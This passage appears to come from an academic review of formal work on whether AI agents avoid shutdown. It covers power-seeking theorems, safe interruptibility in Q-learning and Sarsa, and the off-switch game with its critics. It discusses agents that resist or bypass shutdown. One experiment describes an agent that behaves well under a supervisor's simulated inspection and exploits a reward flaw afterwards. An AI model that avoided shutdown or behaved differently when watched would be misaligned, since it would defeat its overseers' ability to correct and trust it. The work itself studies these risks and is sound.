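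The comparison of DQN with Go-Explore supports part of this. An algorithm that never finds the door cannot learn to go through it, so some ability is necessary, but it may not be sufficient. A capable training method could also produce an agent that reliably powers down under a wide range of rewards, and the theorem would not apply to that behaviour. Like the 2021 theorems, the speculation gives every reward setting equal weight.

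### Goals that fit the training

Training shapes an agent's goals, so a count of all possible reward functions includes many that training has already ruled out. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the goals that training leaves open.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" divides the states of a Markov decision process into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. A *training-compatible goal* is a reward function under which, in every visited state, the action that the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward. More than one goal can fit this definition. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent that always found the coin at the end of the level may have learned to reach either the coin or the end.

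Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned one of these goals and acts optimally for it in new situations. Their result therefore still relies on optimality, but the goal can differ from the reward the designers used. Clark makes the same point in *The Veto Variable* (2026), writing that Krakovna and Kramar's paper "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it".

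In their *shutdown setting*, the agent is in a state it never visited in training. One action leads with certainty to an off state, which is terminal and new to the agent. The other actions lead to other new states. No reward is negative. The agent receives the off state's reward only once, on arrival, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it receives that reward at every step. This difference matters for the section on the structure of the environment.

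### Swapping the reward for shutdown

The proof compares the off state with a *recurrent state*, meaning one that the agent can keep returning to with certainty. The agent must also be able to get there from its new situation with certainty. The value of doing so depends on the *discounted visit count*,

V = E[1(s₁) + γ·1(s₂) + γ²·1(s₃) + …],

where 1(s₁) is 1 if the agent is in the recurrent state after one step and 0 if it is not, and likewise for the later steps. An agent that keeps returning makes infinitely many visits, so V grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Let x be the reward for the off state and y the reward for the recurrent state, and suppose V is greater than 1.

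1. Shutting down earns γx. Going to the recurrent state and returning to it for ever earns at least γyV, because the other states on the way pay zero or more.
2. Suppose the agent's goal favours shutdown over every other action. Then x > yV. Since V > 1 and y is not negative, x is greater than both y and 0.
3. Exchange the two rewards. Shutting down now earns γy, and returning to the recurrent state for ever earns at least γxV.
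4. Since V > 1 and x > y, xV is greater than y. Shutdown is no longer optimal.

The new goal must also be training-compatible. Krakovna and Kramar reason that the agent visited neither state in training, so the exchange does not alter any reward it received there. This is enough only if the agent could not have reached the new states from the training states, for instance because its operators moved it to another building. Suppose instead that a robot spent its training indoors beside an unlocked door. If the exchange gives a high reward to a place in the yard where the robot could stay, going out might have been the best policy. Staying indoors would then not have been optimal, and the new goal would not fit the training. Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions rule out getting back from the new situation to the training states, but not getting from the training states to the new situation.

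### The visit count in numbers

The requirement that V exceed 1 sets a minimum for the discount rate. Suppose an agent first reaches a recurrent state after 10 steps and can return every 5 steps. The first visit has weight γ⁹, the second γ¹⁴ and so on, which gives

V = γ⁹/(1 − γ⁵).

This is about 0.946 at γ = 0.9, which is just too low, and about 2.79 at γ = 0.95, which is enough. The boundary is at roughly γ = 0.903.

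Suppose the reward is 3 in the off state, 1 in this recurrent state and 0 in all other states. At γ = 0.95, the discounted return is 2.85 from shutting down and about 2.65 from the recurrent state, so the agent shuts down. After the two rewards are exchanged, the returns are 0.95 and about 7.94, so the agent stays on. At γ = 0.9, the exchange can fail to make the agent stay on. If the reward is 0.97 in the off state and 1 in the recurrent state, shutting down is slightly better before the exchange and better by a wider margin after it.

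### The n/(n + 1) majority

Let n be the number of recurrent states for which V exceeds 1. Each goal that favours shutdown has n partners, each produced by swapping the off state's reward with that of one of these recurrent states. After a swap, that recurrent state has a higher reward than the off state and the other n − 1 recurrent states, so swaps with different recurrent states produce different goals. The same swap also cannot turn two different goals into the same goal, because repeating it would restore both.

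If N goals in an orbit favour shutdown, at least nN others favour staying on. Without ties, at most N/(N + nN) = 1/(n + 1) of the goals in the orbit favour shutdown, and at least n/(n + 1) favour staying on. A goal can also produce a tie, for example if every new state gives a reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either option. With ties included, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals make staying on at least as likely as shutdown.

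A case with three recurrent states illustrates how the guarantee grows with γ:

| Recurrent state | V at γ = 0.9 | V at γ = 0.95 | V at γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached in 1 step; the agent can stay | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Reached after 10 steps, then every 5 | 0.946 | 2.79 | 38.6 |
| Reached after 100 steps, then every 100 | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 1.54 |
| **n** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Guaranteed majority, n/(n + 1)** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

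With n = 1, the guarantee is only 50%. A 99% guarantee requires 99 recurrent states that the agent can reach soon enough for their rewards to count. As with the average-reward result, n also depends on how finely the model divides the agent's surroundings into states.

If the agent is equally likely to have learned any training-compatible goal, these shares become probabilities. Krakovna and Kramar call power-seeking "predictive" because an observer who does not know which goal the agent learned could still predict that it will probably avoid shutdown.

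### The six assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for further work on how likely they are to hold:

- **The agent learns a goal during training.** They describe a goal as a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, and for simplicity treat it as a reward function.
- **Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible ones.** The proof counts goals, and only this assumption turns the count into a probability. Thorstad's main objection to the theorem concerns this assumption, and the section on whether counting goals predicts behaviour takes it up.
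- **There are finitely many states and actions.**
- **Rewards are never negative.** Otherwise the journey to a recurrent state could cost more than the state is worth.
- **The discount rate is high.** At least one recurrent state must have a visit count above 1.
- **The new situation is very different from training.** The agent cannot get from it to any state that it visited in training, so training places no direct limit on the rewards of the states ahead.

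The second assumption is also incomplete. Rewards can be any non-negative numbers, so there are infinitely many training-compatible goals, and "equally likely" has no single meaning for an infinite set. Thorstad suggests limiting rewards to a range and rounding them, which leaves a finite number of goals. This would preserve the argument, since swapping two rounded rewards produces another allowed goal. Thorstad also points out that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue that agents will often face such situations.

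The theorem's assumptions make it more relevant to some action-output agents than to others. A warehouse robot trained in simulation that first encounters an off-switch in a real building closely matches the theorem's shutdown setting. If its training included shutdowns, some of the relevant rewards are no longer free to vary, and the majority that the theorem guarantees may shrink or disappear.

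### Partial observation and approximate optimality

Unlike the 2021 theorems, Theorem 3.6 does not itself require the agent to see the whole state. The analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* attaches rewards to screens, which do not show everything about the game. But Turner and Tadepalli say they do not see how to apply the theorem to partially observed environments with infinitely many states. They also conjecture that a procedure that gradually approaches a retargetable one will show the same tendencies after some finite time. Value iteration, which computes an optimal policy by repeated improvement, would be an example.

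Clark's August 2026 list of formal results on power-seeking consists of the 2021, 2022 and 2023 theorems and a software toolkit for measuring incentives to seek power. Some other recent work addresses parts of the problem but does not prove a new theorem about shutdown.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training method that can affect which of several compatible goals an agent learns. The method minimises *regret*, the gap between what a policy earns and what the best available policy would earn, in the worst possible mix of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has large regret in levels where the right and wrong goals require different behaviour, so the method discourages the wrong goal even if such levels are rare. The paper proves a bound on the agent's regret that holds for approximately optimal policies and under partial observation.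 An agent trained successfully in this way would not have a goal drawn at random from the compatible ones. But the worst case covers only levels that training can draw on, and Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns a situation outside them.

Shutdown avoidance also requires the agent's behaviour to reflect how its actions affect the switch. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends an earlier theorem to policies that act partly at random and environments that the agent only partly observes. If an agent performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals, an observer can approximately reconstruct the chances of moving between states from its policy alone. One exception is when every state looks the same to the agent, because its best policy then does not depend on those chances. The theorem makes it more plausible that a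 versatile robot's policy would take account of a switch that affects its tasks, but it does not establish whether the robot would avoid shutdown.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, go further and argue that learning itself leads to power-seeking. They study Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts out uncertain about its environment and learns partly by predicting its own actions. *Empowerment* measures how strongly an agent's choice of actions determines what happens next, so it is zero in a terminal off state. Hayashi and Takahashi write a version of it as the sum of empowerment itself and a penalty for the difference between the agent's predicted behaviour and the optimal policy. The penalty shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and they conclude that the agent maximises empowerment.

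That conclusion does not follow from the equation. Removing the penalty makes the sum equal to the empowerment available in the agent's current state, but it does not make the agent move to states with more empowerment. In an off state, both terms can be zero. The argument is purely theoretical, and it supports the claim that agents avoid shutdown much less strongly than the reward swap does.

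## The case that interruption can be made neutral

The power-seeking theorems compare reward functions. Another line of work studies how the agent learns and what it treats as its objective, both of which designers choose directly. Under some learning rules, an agent can go through endless interruptions and still learn the policy it would have learned without them. An agent can also be given an objective that it achieves better by leaving its off-switch working. Thorstad lists both results among the formal arguments against the view that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down.

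### What an interrupted agent should learn

In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, an operator sometimes overrides an agent's actions. Such an agent could learn either the policy that would get the most reward if nobody interrupted it again or the policy that gets the most reward if interruptions continue.

A policy that takes future interruptions into account may avoid them, as Orseau and Armstrong show in an example with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state B for a reward of 1. In B it earns 1 a step, unless the operator overrides it and forces an action worth 0. Without overrides, going to B is worth 2 and staying in A is worth 1.8. If overrides take effect at least half the time, going to B is worth at most 1.75, so the best policy is to stay in A, where the operator never interrupts.

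Their definition of safe interruptibility therefore uses the uninterrupted task as its standard. Let h be the history that the agent has produced so far, overrides included. Let V*(h) be the value of acting optimally from then on with no further overrides, and V^π(h) the value of following the agent's own policy π from then on, also with no further overrides. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every interruption rule I and imposed policy π_INT, some schedule on which the cap θ rises to 1 gives

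V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as learning goes on. In the strong version the gap itself shrinks to zero, and in the weak version only its average over time does.

A designer could meet this standard trivially by training the agent without interruptions and adding the override afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong are interested in an agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it, such as a robot in a changing warehouse.

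### One update in Sarsa and Q-learning

Sarsa and Q-learning are two standard learning rules. Both keep a table of numbers Q(s, a), each estimating the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. After each step the rule moves one entry part of the way towards a target. If the step earned r and led to state s′, the targets are

Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next;

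Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a), taking the largest value over all actions a.

Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the behaviour the agent carries out. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it learns the value of the best available behaviour, even while the agent does something else.

Suppose a robot with discount factor γ = 0.9 can either enter a corridor or take a detour worth 7. Entering the corridor earns nothing and leads to a state where going on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0. Half the time, an operator's override makes the robot turn back.

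| Rule | Target when the robot goes on | Target when the override turns it back | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 4.5 |
| Q-learning | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |

Sarsa learns that the corridor is worth 4.5 and takes the detour, while Q-learning learns that it is worth 9 and goes straight on. Orseau and Armstrong prove the general result that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense, and Sarsa is not, even in the weak sense.

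Safe Sarsa repairs Sarsa with a small change to the rule, drawing a′ from the robot's own policy instead of using the action the override imposed. If the robot explores on a tenth of its steps by picking one of the two moves at random, it goes on 95% of the time under its own policy, and the target averages 8.55. As exploration declines, the target approaches 9, and Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible too.

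This neutrality reduces the reward the robot receives. While the interruptions continue, the Q-learning robot values a corridor at 9 but collects only 4.5 from it on average, so it passes up a detour worth 7. An agent that maximised the reward it actually received would take the detour.

The result also requires the interruption to override the robot's action. Suppose that, half the time, a person instead picks the robot up in the corridor and carries it to a place worth 0. Q-learning's target is then 9 when the robot gets through and 0 when the person carries it off. The average is 4.5, so Q-learning takes the detour as well. It has correctly learned where the corridor leads, and a terminal off state would affect it in the same way. To get the neutral result, designers must make the learning system record the forced move as the robot's own action.

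### Exploration and the cap on interruptions

A robot that an operator always turns back at a doorway never finds out what lies beyond it. This is why θ must stay below 1 during learning. Orseau and Armstrong require the interrupted agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and they give two schedules that achieve this. In one, on the nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability ε = c/√n and the cap is θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. If m actions are available, the chance of trying any particular one on that visit is at least

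(1/m) × ε × (1 − θ) = cc′/(m·n).

Summed over all visits, these chances grow without limit, which is enough to guarantee that the agent tries each action infinitely often.

With c′ = 1, θ reaches 0.9 on the hundredth visit and 0.99 on the ten-thousandth. A robot on its hundredth visit to a dangerous spot would therefore have a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a valid press of the button. The other schedule sets θ = 1 − c′/log t at time step t, so with c′ = 1, θ takes more than 10⁴³ steps to reach 0.99. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable from the start but makes exploration rarer. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

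*Enter the Matrix* (2017) objects to the slow schedule and proposes moving the agent into a virtual world when an operator presses the button. There, the agent appears to go on acting and collecting reward while the real machine does as the operator wishes. The interruption then costs the agent no reward, but only if the simulation is good enough that the agent learns nothing from the switch.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. Their results hold in the limit of infinite training, so they do not bound how much an agent avoids interruption after a given amount of training.

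Orseau and Armstrong also study an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. It works through a fixed list of possible environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen, and occasionally explores at random for a period. If it explores slightly more often than in its original design, it is safely interruptible in the weak sense, with θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). Orseau and Armstrong could not use AIXI, the best-known idealised learner, because it does not reliably converge to optimal behaviour even without interruptions.

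They base their reply to the worry about superintelligent agents on this proof. It shows that an agent can have great learning ability and still be neutral towards overrides. But the designers had to choose an agent that evaluates its options as if the overrides would stop, so the proof does not show that capable agents will usually be neutral.

### The objective behind the learning rule

Orseau and Armstrong's contrast suggests that off-policy learning is what makes an agent neutral, and Leike and colleagues explained their gridworld results in the same way. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation is wrong. They study any process that can change an agent's action between its choice and its execution, including overrides, safety constraints and damaged motors. Safe Sarsa, which they call virtual Sarsa, is on-policy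 and still ignores such changes. What matters is the equation that the learning rule solves in the limit:

- **Q-learning and virtual Sarsa** solve equations in which the agent's chosen actions always take effect. The result is the best policy for a world without overrides.
- **Ordinary Sarsa** (in their terms, empirical Sarsa) allows for overrides at later steps but not at the present one. It can learn to steer away from states where overrides happen.
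- **Evolution strategies**, which vary whole policies and keep those that earn the most, favour any policy that gets round the overrides, by whatever means.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, could be made safely interruptible. This analysis suggests that methods that compare policies only by total reward cannot be, at least without changing what they maximise.

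Langlois and Everitt tested the difference with a supervisor who checks the agent in simulation. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing it properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first simulates its policy, and if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, at a cost of 3. Each method learned the same policy in all 100 training runs:

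| Method | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Reward from that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 3 |

Evolution strategies, which used no language and no model of the supervisor, found a policy that behaves well under inspection and badly afterwards. The two neutral methods received the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because their failures make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

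Neutrality has drawbacks. An agent that ignores every change to its actions also ignores damage to its motors, so it doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself. It also doesn't prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that preparing for a scheduled interruption may need a completely different solution. In their example, operators switch a robot off every night at 2 a.m., and it should leave its work in a safe condition beforehand.

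*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a simulated drone that outputs only turn commands, which a pilot or a collision-avoidance system can temporarily override. The drone's policy keeps a running memory of the flight, which continues to update during the override. After the policy regained control, this altered memory made collisions more likely. The best of three redesigned memories cut collisions after interruptions by 74% and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69%. These interruptions came after training, so a proof about what the agent learns does not protect against them.

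### When several agents learn together

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn to drive fast without following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore does better by tailgating, despite a small penalty, because this deters Adam from braking even though his own car still obeys every override.

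The single-agent proofs assume a fixed environment, so they don't cover this case. Each car is part of the other's environment, and interrupting one changes what the other experiences. With several learners there is also no single optimal policy to use as a standard. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by two conditions on the learning process. First, some schedule of θ that rises to 1 must still let the agents try everything infinitely often. Second, given the current tables, state and action, the next update must not depend on θ.

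Whether Q-learning meets these conditions depends on what each agent can observe. If every agent observes everyone's actions and keeps a value for each combination, an interruption changes only which combination occurs. The reward and next state for a given combination stay the same, so the updates do not depend on θ.

If each agent keeps values only for its own actions, the second condition fails. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the second agent always chooses 0 when it isn't interrupted. The first agent learns that choosing 0 gives a reward of 1. If an operator then forces the second agent to choose 1 nine times out of ten, the first agent's estimate for 0 falls to 0.1 and its estimate for 1 rises to 0.9, so it switches to 1. The first agent uses Q-learning and was never interrupted itself,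 but it has still learned from the interruptions of the second.

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by sending every agent a signal when any agent has been interrupted and having all of them discard that step. Discarding data can mislead a learner. If a system discarded every step that ended in a certain room, its agents would learn as if no action led there. This does not happen in the paper's model because the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the chosen actions, not on where the step leads.

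El Mhamdi and colleagues' guarantee covers single updates, so interruptions can still make some situations more common than others and influence which stable pattern of behaviour a group of agents settles into. The proofs also concern agents that learn with lookup tables, and El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push it towards.

### The off-switch game

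*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changes what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas safe interruptibility leaves its reward as it is. The robot in the paper tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It is considering one action, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

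Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the person always judges correctly, they stop the action exactly when it would do harm, so waiting for their decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving the off switch alone.

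In general, let U be the action's utility to the person and p(U) the chance that the person lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[p(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

which is 6 − 2 = 4 in the example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

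The argument works only if the person's choice carries information about U. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would sometimes lead to acting and sometimes to being off, which on average is never better than choosing the better of the two. The power-seeking theorems treat people this way, so an agent in those theorems has no such reason to wait.

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to a request to shut down. A person's request is evidence that carrying on could end badly, so an agent that cares about the outcome for people should become more willing to stop. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts resistance even after an emphatic request must show why the agent would badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them.

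### People who make mistakes

If the person errs at rate e, the robot in the example loses some good actions and carries out some bad ones. Waiting then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

The value of deferring to the person is 5 at an error rate of 10% and falls to 2, the same as acting alone, at 40%. Above 40%, the robot does better by bypassing the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about an action's value defers only to a perfectly rational person. If the robot is certain the action is worth +10, it gets 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from waiting for the person's decision, where e is the chance that the person wrongly stops it. Any chance of error therefore makes it act without waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds, in a different model, that when the person is imperfectly rational,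 the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting p(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where the e in this formula is the usual mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person in the example errs about 27% of the time, and waiting still yields about 3.3. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

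Δ = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here p′(U) measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow the action as its utility rises. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the person's choices track the action's actual utility. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random.

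Sometimes this formula rightly favours ignoring the switch. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler turn it off, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge. Designers might want to make the car less certain for more capable passengers, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which an overconfident robot may disregard an irrational person and a very uncertain one asks too often to be useful.

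### Neth's objections

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a small error rate can be enough to end deference. A digital assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and it believes that her utility is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Waiting for an unerring Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability e, waiting is worth

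0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e,

so the assistant should book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. The robot in the earlier example could tolerate an error rate of 40%. The hotel assistant tolerates so little because it is already confident, and because a bad booking costs much less than a missed good one. Neth points out that, for any error rate above zero, a confident enough robot will not defer.

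At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would expect booking to be worth about 2.8 even after hearing Alice refuse. It would lose nothing by listening, provided it could still book afterwards. Deferring is different because it commits the assistant to obeying. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Neth shows that the comparison holds for listening but not for obeying.

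Neth also questions whether agents will value information. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to receive information. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for the possibility of updating wrongly, which can sometimes give it reason to refuse free information.

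One reply is that a robot should overrule people when the evidence suggests they are mistaken, as in the toddler example. Neth accepts that this is reasonable if the robot starts with reasonable beliefs. But the game was appealing because designers would not need to write down the right reward function. If people can mislead the robot, designers need to give it the right initial beliefs about human preferences instead, which is presumably just as hard. The objection weakens a guarantee of deference more than it weakens the claim that uncertainty encourages deference. When the robot is unsure about an action that could do great harm, it still has an incentive to defer despite substantial human error.

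### When the person and the robot see different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a robot may bypass a perfectly rational person if each has information the other lacks. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

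| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agreeing on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. When the assistant waits, the person then knows that the code is modern and can avoid the crash by refusing on version 1.0. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest possible.

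Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the person already knows, and that it never needs to defer if the person's observations add nothing to its own. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less often. This happens in a variant with three versions of the operating system when the person is allowed to see the full version number, even though the best expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Adding one more message to those the assistant can send can also reduce deference, although deferring becomes optimal again if the assistant can report everything it has observed.

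In these examples the assistant bypasses the person because doing so serves the person better. That is less alarming than an agent protecting its own goal, but the switch still sometimes fails, which is a problem for an operator who needs it to work every time.

### Which agents the game describes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot has no other way to learn what the person wants. If it did, it might disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere, and then decide whether to act. Clark treats the lack of such alternatives as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person. The game also involves a single decision, whereas a warehouse robot makes thousands, and what it learns from early presses of the switch may make it confident enough to ignore later ones.

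Most action-output agents in the earlier theorems and experiments do not meet the condition about uncertainty. A robot controller trained on a fixed reward treats that reward as its whole task, so it learns nothing from a press of the switch about whether the task was right. Uncertainty about the reward is not enough by itself. In a Markov decision process, an agent that is unsure which of several reward functions is correct, and can never learn more, behaves exactly as if it were certain of their average. The game's incentive arises only if designers also build the agent to treat the press as evidence about what people want.

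## The case that counting goals predicts little about any one agent

Whether a robot controller with a fixed reward avoids its off-switch depends on that reward. The power-seeking theorems count how many goals favour staying on, but an operator has one robot with one goal, so critics doubt that the count predicts much about what that robot will do.

### Stopping at step 436

A hypothetical program plays a game of up to a million steps and can quit or continue at each one. Each of its million possible goals gives a reward of 1 for quitting at one particular step and 0 for quitting at any other. Future rewards are not discounted. The designers want the program to quit at step 436.

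Of the million goals, 999,564 favour quitting later than step 436 and only one favours quitting at that step. Swapping the reward for step 436 with the reward for any later step turns that one goal into one that favours continuing, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies with n = 999,564. Someone who thought all the goals equally likely and saw the program reach step 436 would be almost certain that it would continue.

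But the designers can reward quitting at step 436, and the number of alternative goals doesn't make that goal harder to write down. Training might still be difficult. A learner that starts out quitting or continuing with equal probability at each step reaches step 436 with probability 1/2^435, so the designers would need to guide it there with intermediate rewards or demonstrations. That probability would be the same if the game had 500 steps instead of a million. The number of possible goals is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to train an agent to have a particular one.

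Turner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but may still find it hard to avoid rewarding harmful kinds of power-seeking. This is plausible for a robot that does varied work in a busy building, where nobody can check every state. But it is a claim about designers, and the theorems don't support it. In the million-step game, the count of goals is extremely lopsided, yet the right reward is trivial to specify.

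### What permuted goals say about an actual goal

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes a more general objection using the eight-state example. Suppose the off state has a reward of 3, L1 and L2 have 2 each, R1 and R2 have 1 each, and the other three states have 0. An agent that maximises average reward shuts down, because no other plan averages more than 2. If the off state and R2 swap rewards, the agent goes right instead, and if the off state and L1 swap rewards, it goes left.

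These eight rewards can be arranged in 1,680 ways. Staying on is the only way to maximise average reward under 1,210 of them, shutting down is the only way under 321, and the two tie under the other 149. Thorstad calls such facts motivationally inert. The agent acts on the rewards it has, and the other 1,679 arrangements do not affect its choice.

The count might still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. In that case, a slightly different design or training run would have produced a different goal, so a developer who trains many agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that this assumption needs its own argument. Imagine someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values describes a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could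 easily have become one. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 increases the number of arrangements from 2 to 24 and cuts the share that favours helping from a half to a quarter, but it doesn't make the person any more dangerous.

In the 2021 paper, "most" covers the orbit of every reward function, so the result does not depend on a guess about which rewards are common. That should satisfy a reader who suspects that the result comes from a convenient probability distribution, but it doesn't meet Thorstad's objection. Turner and colleagues correctly say that their results apply even when the reward function is known, but anyone who knows the reward function can work out the optimal policy directly and has no use for the orbit.

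A little information is enough to reverse a majority of this size. If the designers' methods made each arrangement that favours shutdown four times as likely as each one that favours staying on, shutdown would be slightly more likely overall. The designers could also assign the 3 to the off state, since all 210 arrangements that do so favour shutdown.

The design problem is still hard under that last remedy, because an agent that prefers the off state switches itself off immediately and does no work. Thornley has proved a result of this kind about single agents, without counting goals, which Thorstad examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of what happens afterwards. If it prefers what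 it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will try to prevent a press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one. Thorstad disputes the assumption about tampering for agents that care about people's requests. But for an agent that meets Thornley's conditions, the result gives a better reason to expect shutdown avoidance than any majority of goals does, because it starts from that agent's own preferences.

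A reward function gives each state a single number, which can already combine everything the agent values about that state. So Thorstad's point about the informal argument, that real agents may have several conflicting goals, does not carry over to the theorems.

### Whether training makes all compatible goals equally likely

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem yields a probability only if the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training.

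Thorstad's counterexample is a person who comes across someone's unattended pet albino snake. A decent person walks away, even if they have never been in this situation before. They could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children, but the number of options hardly affects what they will do. If all goals compatible with past experience were equally likely, each goal that favours walking away would be matched by an equally likely one that favours theft. The chance of walking away would then be at most a half, and would fall as the number of options grew. Thorstad argues that past experience doesn't leave all these goals equally likely, for people or for AI systems. A system that has learned what theft is, and doesn't steal garden snakes, is unlikely to steal an albino one.

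Much of the evidence Thorstad cites for this comes from language models, but the point does not depend on language. A warehouse robot that has learned to stop at red lamps indoors will probably also stop at a red lamp in the yard. But under the equal-likelihood assumption, its indoor training has no bearing on what it does in the yard.

Training can still produce the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to harvest them as fast as possible and caused deforestation in new environments. Thorstad plays these cases down because many involve very simple systems. That is less reassuring for action-output agents, since both of these agents are examples. But each agent pursued something that had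 been associated with reward in training, not an arbitrary goal, so these cases also count against the assumption that all goals are equally likely.

The theorem can tolerate some inequality. Let n be the number of goals that Krakovna and Kramar can make from each shutdown-favouring goal by swapping rewards. Suppose that no goal favouring shutdown is more than k times as likely as any of its n partners. Then the chance that the agent's goal favours shutdown is at most

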